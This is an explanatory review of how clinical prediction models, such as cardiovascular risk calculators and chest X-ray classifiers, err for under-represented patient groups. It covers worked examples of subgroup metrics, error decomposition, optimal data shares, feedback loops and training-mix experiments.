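# How predictive models fail under-represented groups, and how the harm is detected after deployment

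## Under-representation and the harms it can cause

A predictive model in medicine estimates how likely a person is to have a disease or to develop one later. Developers fit it to training data, which are past records showing how facts about patients, such as age, blood pressure or a scan, relate to an outcome. Hospitals and clinics use models ranging from short equations on a web page to large neural networks to help decide who gets a test, a drug or a specialist's time. The training data never exactly match the patients on whom doctors use the model. Under-representation is one kind of mismatch, in which a group's records are too few, too sparse or too atypical compared with those patients.

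The Pooled Cohort Equations, the heart-risk calculator that American guidelines recommended until 2026, can underestimate risk for South Asian patients. *Are Current Lipid Guidelines Adequate for South Asian Patients?* (Fernando and De Silva, 2026) describes a large American health system where South Asian patients in the low-risk band had a predicted ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke of 1.8%, but an observed risk of 4.9%. Part of the reason, according to the paper, is that South Asian patients often carry the same amount of cholesterol in a larger number of small, harmful particles, which the calculator does not count. Patients whose risk is underestimated may go home with advice about exercise but no prescription.

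The American Heart Association's *Heart disease 'calculators' may fail to predict higher risk* (2021) includes older British figures that show a similar pattern. Over about eleven years, 6.8% of people of South Asian ancestry had a heart attack, a stroke or a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 4.4% of people of European ancestry. Diabetes, blood pressure and belly fat explained only some of the difference.

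### From a score to a decision

A predicted probability causes harm only when someone acts on it. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps from prediction to treatment for UTICalc, a calculator for urinary infections in feverish children under two. Its 2018 version used five yes-or-no facts about the child: age under one year, a category combining sex and circumcision, race, a fever above 39°C, and whether the fever had another likely source. The model uses these to calculate the probability of infection. If the probability is 2% or more, the advice is to take a urine sample by catheter, which is uncomfortable. The urine results then go into another model, and if that model gives a probability of 5% or more, the advice is to start antibiotics.

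A threshold, or cut-off, is the risk score above which a clinic flags a person for an action, and choosing one requires a judgement about which mistake is worse. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of women with an ovarian tumour, who may have either advanced or conservative surgery. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for the chance of cancer. This means accepting that up to nine women will have advanced surgery for a benign tumour for each woman whose cancer it treats. In general, the accepted number of false alarms per true case at a threshold of *t* is (1 − *t*)/*t*, which is 19 at 5% and 1.5 at 40%. When researchers asked clinicians in several countries which threshold they would use for these tumours, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%.

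The arithmetic also shows what a biased score does. PREVENT, the calculator that replaced the Pooled Cohort Equations, comes with a ladder of actions that Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, set out: at 3% the doctor and patient discuss a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug), at 5% the doctor starts one, and at 10% the doctor prescribes a high-intensity dose. Now suppose some calculator understated a group's risk in the ratio of 1.8 to 4.9 right across the scale. Members of that group would reach the 5% line only when their true risk was close to 14%. Doctors would then be accepting about six unneeded prescriptions per needed one for them, and nineteen for everybody else, without anyone having chosen to. (The ratio comes from low scorers on the older calculator, which overestimates risk for some other South Asian patients, so this is an illustration and not an estimate.)

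### Four ways to be missing

The simplest form of under-representation is when a dataset includes few people from a group. In one widely used set of American intensive-care records, 70.6% of the data came from white patients and 9.6% from Black patients (Afrose, Song and colleagues, 2022, *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*). UK Biobank, a research collection of about half a million British volunteers, is 94% white and has only 3,552 Black participants.

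A group can also have a fair number of people in the data but incomplete records for them. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a 2026 review, describes work by Juhn and colleagues on childhood asthma in which 41% of poorer children lacked relevant records, compared with 24% of better-off children. The model's error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter. One cause is that American care is split across providers who do not link their files. *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model* explains that model builders cannot see visits to unlinked clinics, and people with poor access to care are more likely to have such gaps.

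Groups with incomplete records tend to become under-represented in study data because researchers often filter for complete records. *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* (Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues, 2025) applied 19 common filters, such as "has at least one recorded medication" or "has two years of follow-up", to four databases covering about 12 million patients. In three of the four, the filters removed a larger share of Black patients than of any other group. At the Los Angeles hospital in the study, 16 of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of white patients. Tests of finished models can also exclude patients with incomplete records. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) had to leave out 339,715 of some 755,000 eligible patients,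 or 45%, because at least one key measurement was missing.

Under-representation is harder to spot when a group's records look plentiful and complete but come from unusual members of the group. *Artificial intelligence for predicting and preventing adverse pregnancy outcomes* describes this problem in pregnancy data. Healthier women attend more routine visits and so supply more of the data, specialist hospitals add a surplus of severe cases, and women without insurance or transport hardly appear. *Missing by omission* (Goyder, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) connects the British version of this problem to the "inverse care law" of the Welsh family doctor Julian Tudor Hart, which states that the people who most need care are the least likely to get it. People in poor districts more often have undiagnosed high blood pressure, so they can appear healthy in their records. Collecting more records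 from the same clinics would only add more of the patients who already reach them.

Some groups are missing from the data entirely. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this happens. Some health systems cannot afford to curate data at all, which excludes whole countries, and some researchers delete patients who do not fit the categories in the file, such as those who are neither male nor female when the field allows only those two options. The software still returns a number for people who were left out. Sometimes nobody can tell whether a group is missing, because the data do not record the relevant trait. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a warning system built from Swiss intensive-care records that have no field for ethnicity or income.

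None of these four conditions guarantees an error. Asian people made up about 3% of the data behind PREVENT, yet Yan and colleagues found that predicted risk of heart attack and stroke closely matched observed risk in 25,182 Asian Indian patients in Northern California. (Fernando and De Silva write that nobody has validated PREVENT in South Asians, but Yan and colleagues did, though in one health system and in emigrants rather than people living in South Asia.) Black people made up about 9% of the data, and the equations underestimated their risk. The dataset was so large that 3% of it is more than 80,000 people, and that number may matter more than the share. The next section explains mathematically how a small share can make a fitted model less accurate for a group.

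### Faults that more data will not cure

Two other faults can produce the same unequal errors. One is in the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, which may differ from the outcome that matters. Hoche and colleagues wanted to predict circulatory failure, but their records did not show who had suffered it, so they used high blood lactate together with a mean arterial pressure below 65 as a stand-in. This is a poor measure for neurological patients, who often receive drugs that hold their pressure up. Training on ten times as many of these patients would only reinforce the error. In a well-known case, a US algorithm used health costs as its label for health needs and so understated how ill Black patients were.

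The other fault lies in the measurement. If an oxygen sensor read three points too high on dark skin, a hospital that recruited thousands more dark-skinned patients would collect thousands more wrong readings. Body mass index has a milder version of the problem. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* that the same value goes with different body composition and health risks in different ethnic groups. Afrose and colleagues, who rebalance data by duplicating records from under-represented groups, say that neither their method nor competing ones can correct for underdiagnosis or faulty measurement.

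### Measuring the error, group by group

This field relies mainly on four measures, which can be defined using a made-up clinic. The clinic has 10,000 patients, 9,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B, and 10% of each group has the disease. Its model gives only two scores, 40% and 2.5%. The threshold is 10%, so the clinic flags everyone who scores 40%.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
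| People with the disease | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| ...whom the model flags | 720 | 40 | 760 |
| **Sensitivity** | 80% | 40% | 76% |
| People without the disease | 8,100 | 900 | 9,000 |
| ...whom the model leaves unflagged | 7,020 | 840 | 7,860 |
| **Specificity** | 87% | 93% | 87% |
| **AUC** | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| **Calibration:** average predicted risk | 10% | 6.25% | 9.6% |
| **Calibration:** observed risk | 10% | 10% | 10% |

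Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, and those it misses are false negatives. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom the model does not flag, and those it does flag are false positives. AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk, so about 10% of people given a 10% risk should have the outcome. The table gives only group averages, which are the loosest check of calibration.

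A manager who saw only the right-hand column would not see how badly the model does in group B. The model finds 76% of all cases, and its average prediction is within half a point of the truth, but it misses 60 of the 100 sick people in group B. That group makes up a tenth of the clinic and a quarter of the missed cases. The smaller the group, the less its errors change the overall figure. If B were 1% of the clinic, overall sensitivity would be 79.6%.

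The doctors might not notice either. In both groups, 40% of the people the model flags have the disease, so the alerts look equally trustworthy. But among the people it does not flag, 2.5% of those in group A are ill, compared with 6.7% in group B. The ratio between these two rates is close to the ratio in the South Asian figures above.

A model can have a high AUC and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of dividing every ovarian-cancer prediction by 100. The AUC would not change, because the ranking stays the same, but no woman would reach the threshold for advanced surgery. In 2022, Afrose and colleagues reported that a neural network they had trained to predict deaths in hospital had an overall accuracy of 0.85 and an AUC of 0.86, but identified only 60.9% of the deaths. They call the high scores misleading. Van Calster and colleagues instead hold that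 AUC correctly measures ranking and was never meant to measure other aspects of performance. The second view seems right, but a hospital that checks only AUC could still miss these problems.

Afrose and colleagues also found that of the patients under 30 whom the model predicted would die, 9% did, compared with 40% across all ages. Some of that difference would arise in any model, because young patients die less often, so false alarms make up more of their alerts. The cause of a gap between groups can't be inferred from the gap alone. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, an intensive-care study from October 2026, the AUC was 0.90 overall but 0.85 for patients aged 80 and over, even though they made up nearly a fifth of the test data. Sometimes the gap is reversed. *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* (2024) tested models of childhood obesity and found them slightly more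 accurate for African American children and for those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

### What the errors do to people

A patient with a false negative misses help they would have received had the model judged their need correctly. The woman with the 1.8% score misses a discussion of statins. People with HIV may be in a similar position. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations* (2025) reports that, at two San Francisco health systems, switching to PREVENT would lead to statins being strongly recommended for many fewer people with HIV, although statins are known to help them. The study compared one calculator with another, so it shows that treatment would change but only suggests that health could suffer.

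False positives lead to unnecessary treatment or scrutiny. Danish doctors judge fetal growth against charts built from Scandinavian births. Chakradeo and colleagues warn that a healthy but naturally smaller baby of Southeast Asian descent can fall below the cutoff for "small". The parents may face extra scans, worry, and perhaps a decision about early delivery. The same chart can err in the other direction for groups whose babies tend to be larger.

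When places are limited, an error in one person's score can give a place to someone else. Suppose the clinic in the table has a few spare check-ups for unflagged patients and assigns them by score. Every unflagged patient has the same score of 2.5%, so those in group B get no priority, though they are ill 2.7 times as often.

Excluding a group from a model's use is a less visible harm, and it can result from good practice. Hoche and colleagues advise developers who cannot fix a model's poor performance in a small group to document it and restrict the model's use. This spares the group the bad predictions but also denies it the tool's benefits. *An introduction to digital determinants of health* (2024) uses the term "health data poverty" for this inability to benefit from an innovation because adequate data are lacking. Developers could build a separate model for the group, but it would have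 to learn from the same few records, and Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) caution in *From bedside to bench* that the added uncertainty could leave the group worse off.

Unequal error rates do not always lead to unequal outcomes. The makers of UTICalc removed race from its inputs in 2022, which brought its sensitivity for Black children closer to its sensitivity for other children. Anderson and colleagues then used a decision tree to estimate the consequences, valuing each outcome by its cost to a patient or insurer. Many individual recommendations changed: of 112 Black children, 27 gained a catheter test and 7 lost one. The expected value of the outcomes barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499 on a scale where higher is better. This result calls for some caution because money is a rough measure of a sick child's welfare and the sample was small. The difference in outcomes between the groups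 did shrink by about half, but chance could explain that.

### Wider gaps and smaller gains

Whether a tool makes an existing disparity worse depends on how each group fared before the tool was introduced, which a table of sensitivities does not show. Suppose that doctors working unaided caught 60% of cases in group A and 50% in group B, and that with the model in the table they catch 80% and 40%. Detection in group B has fallen, and the gap between the groups has grown from 10 points to 40. If they instead caught 55% in group B with the model, both groups would benefit, but the gap would still grow to 25 points. The economists Glied and Lleras-Muney proposed that new health technology tends to have this second effect, where everyone gains but the gap widens, because better-educated people adopt it first and make better use of it.

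People disagree about whether the milder case is an injustice, and the answer affects which model a hospital should choose. Hoche and colleagues describe an egalitarian rule, under which the hospital picks the model with the smallest difference between the best-served and worst-served groups, and a "maximin" rule, under which it picks the model that does most for the worst-served group, regardless of the difference. If one model catches 80% of cases in one group and 55% in the other, and a second model catches 54% and 52%, the egalitarian rule favors the second, though it finds fewer cases in both groups. Hoche and colleagues prefer maximin where the worse-served group is large, or where its members run a higher risk of serious complications when the model is wrong.

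## Why a model fitted to an unrepresentative sample errs for the missing group

Developers rarely train a model by the egalitarian rule or by maximin. Standard training software searches for the version of the model with the lowest average error over all the training records, whoever they belong to. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the average for a whole population as a sum of group errors:

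population error = γ₁R₁ + γ₂R₂ + …

Here γ is a group's share of the population and R is the average error within that group. If a group makes up 10% of the population, cutting its error from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the overall average error by 0.01, while the same improvement in the other 90% lowers it by 0.09. Training weights each group by its share of the training data, so a group with 10% of the patients but 2% of the records has a weight of only 2%.

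### A prediction that is right on average

Suppose 10,000 patients have the same test result. Of these, 9,000 are in group A, where the true risk of disease is 10%, and 1,000 are in group B, where it is 20%. A model whose only input is the test result has to give all 10,000 patients the same prediction.

The table shows the avoidable squared error that different predictions would produce. Squared error is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none), and the avoidable part comes from the distance between the prediction and the group's true risk.

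| Prediction for everyone | Avoidable error, group A | Avoidable error, group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 |
| 11% | 0.0001 | 0.0081 | **0.0009** |
| 15% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 20% | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0090 |

The average error is lowest when the model predicts 11% for everyone, which is the average risk (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20%). Log loss, the other common measure of error, gives the same answer. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is 15% or more, they will treat nobody. That is correct for group A, but it leaves everyone in group B untreated, including the 200 who have the disease.

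As in the made-up clinic earlier, the problem would not show in the overall figures. The model predicts 1,100 cases among the 10,000 patients, which is the actual number. Its average squared error is 0.0979, less than 1% above the 0.0970 that would result from giving each patient their group's true risk.

Collecting ten times as many records in the same proportions would not help. The 100,000 people would include 9,000 cases in group A and 2,000 in group B, which is still 11% overall. The margin of error would shrink from about 0.6 percentage points to 0.2, but the estimate would remain wrong for group B.

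Changing each group's share of the records would not solve the problem either. The prediction reaches 15% only when group B supplies half the records, and doctors would then treat everyone, including 9,000 people in group A whose risk is too low to justify treatment. For doctors to treat both groups correctly, the model needs information that distinguishes them, such as group membership or, preferably, whatever causes the difference in risk.

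### Three assumptions that can fail

The model in the example fails because it relies on the assumption that the same inputs imply the same risk. This assumption also fails in diabetes screening. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) predicted diabetes from age and body mass index in a survey of about 18,000 American adults. Among people with a predicted risk of 1%, about 1% had diabetes, but among Asian people with the same predicted risk, about 2% did. Under American guidance, screening is worthwhile above a risk of roughly 1.5%, so the model would wrongly leave some Asian patients unscreened. White patients with a predicted risk of 2% had a true risk just under 1.5%, so the model would also send some of them for unnecessary screening. The miscalibration persisted after the researchers added ten more inputs, including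 waist size, family history, income and insurance.

How much this error matters depends on how far the affected people's risk is from the threshold. Coots and colleagues found that 84% of Asian people would get the same screening decision with or without race and ethnicity in the model. Most of those whose decision changed had a risk close to 1.5%, where screening does about as much good as harm. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, a 2025 follow-up on heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues counted the benefit of treating someone who has the disease as 1 and subtracted the threshold for every person treated. On this scale, treating group B in the example above would give a net benefit of 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05 per person, or 50 units for the whole group. If group B's true risk were 16%, the model would still miss all 1,000 people,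 but the loss would be only 10 units.

In the follow-up, at least 95% of people got the same decision whether or not the model included race, and no racial or ethnic group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 people from including it. But if statins were rationed to the quarter of people at highest risk, including race would gain about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients, because the cutoff would be far above the point where benefit and harm balance. Both studies assume that treatment is equally valuable to every group, and the follow-up also assumes that the predictions that include race are correct.

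A shared model also assumes that a recorded value means the same thing for everyone. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested this with family history of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults from the southeastern United States. White participants who reported an affected relative had 1.74 times the odds of developing the cancer within ten years. For Black participants the odds ratio was 0.98, so recorded family history had no visible association with the cancer. A single model without race gave family history an odds ratio of 1.26 for everyone. The model averaged across groups, as in the 11% example, but it averaged the effect of an input instead of the level of risk. It underestimated risk for Black participants, even though they made up 69% of the sample.

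Zink and colleagues attribute much of the difference to under-reporting, since Black participants more often did not know their family history and less often reported an affected relative, despite having slightly more cancer. But under-reporting alone would not be enough to explain it. Suppose 100 people in 1,000 have an affected relative and a 2% risk, and the other 900 have a 1% risk. If half of the 100 are recorded as having no family history, the people recorded as "yes" still have a 2% risk, and those recorded as "no" have a 1.05% risk. The ratio falls from 2 to about 1.9, which is still far from 1. Some of the "yes" answers must also have been wrong, or something else must differ between the groups. The researchers allow for other kinds of misreporting, and the difference remained when they coded the answers in other ways.

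The remaining assumption is that a missing test means the same thing for everyone. Doctors often skip a test because the patient looks well, and developers often fill the gap with a normal value. But some patients go untested because they can't pay. Citing a national study of low-income adults in states that did not expand Medicaid, *The coverage gap in PREVENT* reports that 93.7% of insured people got the cholesterol checks they needed, compared with 72.6% of uninsured people. Suppose that untested patients in group A were skipped because they looked well and have a 2% risk, while those in group B couldn't pay and have a 10% risk. If group B supplies a tenth of the untested records, the model will give every untested patient a risk of 2.8%. The problem is worse when the test also defines the outcome, because developers then commonly label untested patients as free of the disease, as *Racial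 differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* explains.

Testing rates are sometimes similar across racial groups. In *Potential source of bias in AI models*, Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025) examined who gets a lactate test, a key blood test for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). They expected to find racial differences, but among 15,601 intensive-care patients with sepsis, Black patients had slightly higher odds of a test on the first day than white patients, and Asian and Hispanic patients had about the same odds as white patients. These patients were already in intensive care, where lactate is often part of a standard panel. Differences seem more likely for tests that depend on a patient booking and paying for a visit.

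### Bias, variance and noise

More data can fix only some errors. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) separates these from the rest by splitting each group's error into three parts. If many teams each drew a training set of the same size from the same population and fit the same kind of model, their predictions for any one kind of patient would differ a little.

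- Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction from the recorded facts, including group membership.
- Bias is the error that comes from the distance between the teams' average prediction and the best possible one.
- Variance is the error that comes from the scatter of the teams' predictions around their average.

A group's expected error is the sum of its noise, bias and variance. The gap between two groups is therefore the difference in noise plus the difference in bias plus the difference in variance, ignoring the sign of the total. For the model that predicts about 11% for everyone, the squared errors are:

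| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0900 | 0.1600 |
| Bias | 0.0001 | 0.0081 |
| Variance, with 100 records in all | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Variance, with 10,000 records in all | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

More data of the same kind reduces only the variance. Reducing bias requires a model that can fit both groups, which here needs an input that separates them. Reducing noise requires new measurements that better predict who will fall ill.

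Most of the gap between the groups in this table is noise. Outcomes in group B are harder to predict because a 20% risk is closer to a coin toss than a 10% risk is. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap unless it gets new information or makes worse predictions than it could. But group B goes untreated because of the bias, which is only about a ninth as large as the difference in noise. Comparing only the groups' total errors would mostly measure how unpredictable their illnesses are.

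Group size matters much more once a model can tell the groups apart, because it then has to estimate group B's risk from group B's records alone. If the true risk is 20% and there are 25 such records, there is a 23% chance that fewer than 15% of them show the disease. The model would then leave the whole group untreated. The chance falls to 8% with 100 records and to below one in ten thousand with 1,000. Giving each of the 25 records ten times the weight would not help here, because the estimate would still rest on the same 25 people.

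Fitting a separate model for each group can raise error rates. Chen and colleagues found that it did so in both of the groups they compared, because neither model was fitted to the other group's records. A shared model has less variance but may have more bias, and which matters more depends on how many records the group has and how much its members differ from everyone else.

In one hospital study, a group's size did not determine its error rate. Researchers predicted deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only 3.4% of the data, compared with 70.8% for white patients. Errors in all five ethnic groups fell as the training set grew, but appeared to level off. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% in one ethnic group to 30% in another. The researchers suggest looking for clusters of patients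 with gaps like this to decide where to collect more records or measure additional variables.

Using a larger or more flexible model, another common remedy for bias, does not always work. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* describes work by Gregory and colleagues, who used a flexible method with 78 inputs to infer patients' social circumstances from their medical records. The method performed poorly for non-white and Hispanic patients. Too simple a model seems an unlikely cause, but variance, noise or poor records could explain the result. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) analyzes ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. It shows mathematically that some differences in error between groups remain however large the model becomes, and that having more inputs than records can make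 them worse.

Developers can estimate the variance part of a model's error by refitting the model on random subsets of the data, but noise and bias are hard to separate when there are many inputs. Comparing two models on the same patients helps, because the noise is the same for both and cancels out. Chen and colleagues assume that any new records come from the same population as the old ones. They also leave aside errors in the labels, which would mean that noise, bias and variance were all measured against the wrong target.

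The formula is also less simple for yes-or-no decisions, where scatter can help a group that the typical model gets wrong. With 100 records in all, about 13% of the models that cannot separate the groups would predict 15% or more by chance, and doctors using them would treat group B. With 10,000 records this would almost never happen, so in this example more data makes group B slightly worse off.

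*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) uses a simpler check, which compares the share of a group that the model flags with the share that has the outcome. The group's error rate can't be lower than the difference between the two. In the worked example, the model flags nobody in group B and 20% of the group is ill, so it must be wrong for at least 20% of the group. In intensive-care records, a larger difference went with lower accuracy in every ethnic group, which is partly guaranteed because the difference sets a minimum error rate.

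The check can mislead when a missed case is worse than a false alarm. At a threshold of 15%, doctors should treat everyone in group B. The model would then flag 100% of the group, although only 20% are ill, and its accuracy there would fall from 80% to 20%. Accuracy gives an unneeded treatment the same weight as a missed disease, but a 15% threshold implies that the missed disease is worse.

### How error falls as records accumulate

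Rolf and colleagues propose a formula for how a group's error depends on the size and makeup of the training data:

error in group g ≈ σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of records from the group, and n is the number from all groups together. The values of σ, τ and δ can differ between groups.

The term σ²·n_g^(−p) is the error that only the group's own records can reduce. A large σ means the model has a lot to learn that is specific to the group. The exponent p sets how quickly the error falls as the group's records increase. If p is 1, doubling the records halves this term. If p is 0.5, halving it takes four times as many records. Rolf and colleagues estimated a p of 0.2 for skin photographs of patients aged 55 and over, and at that value halving the term takes 32 times as many.

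The term τ²·n^(−q) is the error that records from any group can reduce. For instance, if age raises risk in the same way in both groups, records from group A help the model learn the effect of age in group B. The exponent q plays the same role here as p does for the group's own records.

The last term, δ, is the error that remains however much data the developers collect, and it consists of noise and any remaining bias.

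A simple linear model shows where the formula comes from. Suppose every input has the same effect in both groups, but one group has a higher baseline. The model has to estimate that baseline from the group's own records, which adds an error proportional to 1/n_g. It can estimate the shared effects from everyone's records, which adds an error roughly proportional to the number of inputs divided by n. If developers fitted a separate model for each group, τ would be zero, because records from outside the group would contribute nothing. σ would be zero if group membership made no difference to the prediction and the model correctly ignored it.

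One might expect the lowest error for the population as a whole to come from training data that mirror the population. The formula gives a different answer. Minimizing total error for a fixed number of records gives each group a share of the data proportional to

(γσ²)^(1/(p+1))

where γ is again the group's share of the population. When p is 1 and σ is the same for both groups, this is proportional to the square root of γ. A group with 10% of the population should then supply 25% of the records.

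The reason is that each added record improves a group's predictions less than the one before. In a sample of 1,000 records that mirrors the population, group A has 900 and group B has 100. One more record from group B improves predictions for only a tenth of the population, but it improves them so much more that it reduces total error nine times as much as one more record from group A. If the sample stays at 1,000 but group B's share rises from 100 records to 250, the σ term falls by 60% for group B and rises by 20% for group A, whose records drop to 750. The population average of that term falls by a fifth. Fairness and overall accuracy do not conflict here, because more records from the smaller group improve both.

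Group B's best share depends on the exponent p and on σ. It is about 19% when p is 0.5 and about 14% when p is 0.2. If σ² for group B were a ninth of its value for group A, meaning that group B's own records improved the model much less, the best share would be back at 10% when p is 1. Rolf and colleagues prove that it is best to over-represent any group that is smaller than average, provided that σ is equal across groups and above zero.

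All of this assumes that the exponents are the same for every group, that each group already has some minimum number of records, and that adding records from any group never does harm. Rolf and colleagues report exceptions in their own data. They also found the fitted values unstable, as did Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*. The result also concerns average error, so it does not carry over directly to AUC, which is not an average of separate group scores. The next section covers the experiments.

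The formula also doesn't account for the problem in the 11% example. If group B supplied 25% of that model's records, the prediction for everyone would rise to 12.5%, and doctors would still treat nobody. The recommended share helps only if the model can represent how group B differs. Rolf and colleagues make a similar point about systems designed around a majority group, where following the formula might mean collecting ever more minority data when choosing better inputs would help more.

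### When badly served people leave

The calculations so far take the training data as fixed. But if people who get bad predictions stop using a service, they also stop supplying records to it, and the next version of the model will give them even less weight. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, analyzed this process for systems such as speech recognizers, which developers retrain on data from current users.

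In their model, the number of people in a group at the next round is

(current members × share who stay) + newcomers

and the share who stay falls as the group's error rises. Suppose that the share who leave equals the error rate and that each group gains 1,000 newcomers per round. A group with a constant 10% error rate will settle at 10,000 members, since 1,000 then leave each round. A group with a 20% error rate will settle at 5,000. The retrained model then gives the worse-served group half the weight of the other, even though equal numbers of people joined.

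A model that starts out equally accurate for two groups can still come to fail one of them. Hashimoto and colleagues give an example in which the correct answer is −1 for everyone in one group and +1 for everyone in the other, and the model must predict the same number for everyone. When the groups are equal in size, the number that minimizes average squared error is 0, and both groups have an error of 1. If chance makes the groups slightly unequal, at 1,010 and 990 people, the best number moves by 0.01 toward the larger group's answer. That group's error falls to about 0.98 and the other's rises to about 1.02. If the share of people who stay is e^(−error), about 37.5% of the larger group and 36.1% of the smaller group remain. After equal numbers of newcomers bring the total back to 2,000, the groups have about 1,011 and 989 people. The imbalance has grown by roughly a tenth, and it keeps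 growing in later rounds until the model fits only one of the groups.

Whether an imbalance grows or fades depends on how much improving accuracy for one group reduces it for the other, and on how strongly people react to errors. If people left at the same rate regardless of their error, the imbalance in this example would shrink each round, because equal numbers of newcomers join each group. In a simulation with two groups that needed different decision rules, the standard method began with similar, high accuracy for both. In most runs, one group's accuracy dropped sharply after about 300 rounds of retraining.

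Hashimoto and colleagues tested a different training method, distributionally robust optimization, which gives extra weight to the people with the largest errors and ignores those with small ones. Developers can use it without knowing who belongs to which group, but they have to guess how small the smallest group might be. In the simulation, it kept accuracy at about 80% for the worse-served group. Its weakness for medical data is that a patient with a wrong label also has a large error and would get extra weight. The researchers call the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, because the people it protects may not match any group known to suffer discrimination.

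The evidence about real people is limited. The researchers asked 1,000 online workers to retype tweets in either African-American English or standard American English with an autocomplete tool, and to say whether they would keep using it. The researchers assigned the tweets, so the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they were typing. For African-American English, about 70% said they would keep using the standard tool and 85% the robust one. The researchers did not observe anyone leaving over successive rounds, but simulated those rounds from the survey answers.

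The theory assumes that every group reacts to errors in the same way, that newcomers arrive at a constant rate, and that developers retrain the model each round on whoever remains. These assumptions fit a phone app better than a hospital. Patients often do not know that a model scored them, so if they leave, the more likely reason is the care they received. Clinical models also tend to change slowly. The Pooled Cohort Equations were about 13 years old when American guidelines replaced them. A feedback loop could still develop in medicine if poor care drives people away from the clinics whose records will train the next model, but it would probably take years.

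## Experiments that change who is in the training data

Researchers can test directly whether a group's share of the training data affects a model's accuracy for that group. They draw several training sets of the same size from a large collection of records, varying one group's share. They then fit the same kind of model to each set and measure each model's accuracy separately for each group, using the same held-out patients. If accuracy for women changes as their share of the training data goes from 0% to 100%, the mix must have caused the change, since nothing else differed.

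The training sets have to be the same size, so each woman added to a set replaces a man. Otherwise, a set with more women would also have more records, and researchers couldn't separate the two effects. They also repeat the procedure with new random draws, because a single draw might happen to favor one group.

### Sex balance in chest X-rays

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained neural networks to recognize 14 chest conditions, with women supplying 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images (*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, 2020). The male and female images included equal numbers of cases of each condition, so differences in how often each sex was ill could not explain the results. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data.

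Models trained only on X-rays of men had a lower AUC for women than models trained only on X-rays of women, and the reverse held for men. When one sex made up just 25% of the training images, the average AUC for that sex was still significantly lower than with a balanced set. However, raising the share of women's images from 50% to 100% made little difference to the AUC for women. The pattern held for two other network designs and in a second collection of X-rays.

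Three years later, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, studied the same two image collections, one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and one called CheXpert. For most combinations of disease and collection, models did not consistently do better on the sex that supplied most of the training images, which suggests that imbalance is not the only cause of the gap. With pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), models did better on men in the NIH images even when they had trained only on women. In CheXpert, they did better on women.

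Weng and colleagues changed the experiment to use one image per patient, because some patients in the NIH collection had as many as 184 X-rays and a few people could dominate the training. Where they could, they chose an image that showed disease, because they distrusted the "healthy" labels. Software had produced the labels from radiologists' reports, and it tended to interpret "no change from previous" as no disease. AUC was considerably higher than when they picked each patient's image at random, which they took as a sign that many of the "healthy" images came from sick people.

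The two studies partly agree. Weng and colleagues also found that the mix of groups in the training data affected AUC, strongly for some diseases, but they reject the idea that balancing the data would close the gap.

One suspected cause of the remaining gap was breast tissue, which can hide the lower part of the lungs. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that breast tissue also causes trouble for human radiologists. Weng and colleagues cut off the bottom two fifths of every image and retrained the models. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, and the gap remained. They then trained pneumothorax models on each collection and tested them on both. Large gaps appeared only on NIH test images, whichever collection the model was trained on. This suggests that the gap came from something about the NIH test images or their labels.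 If so, no change to the training mix would have removed it.
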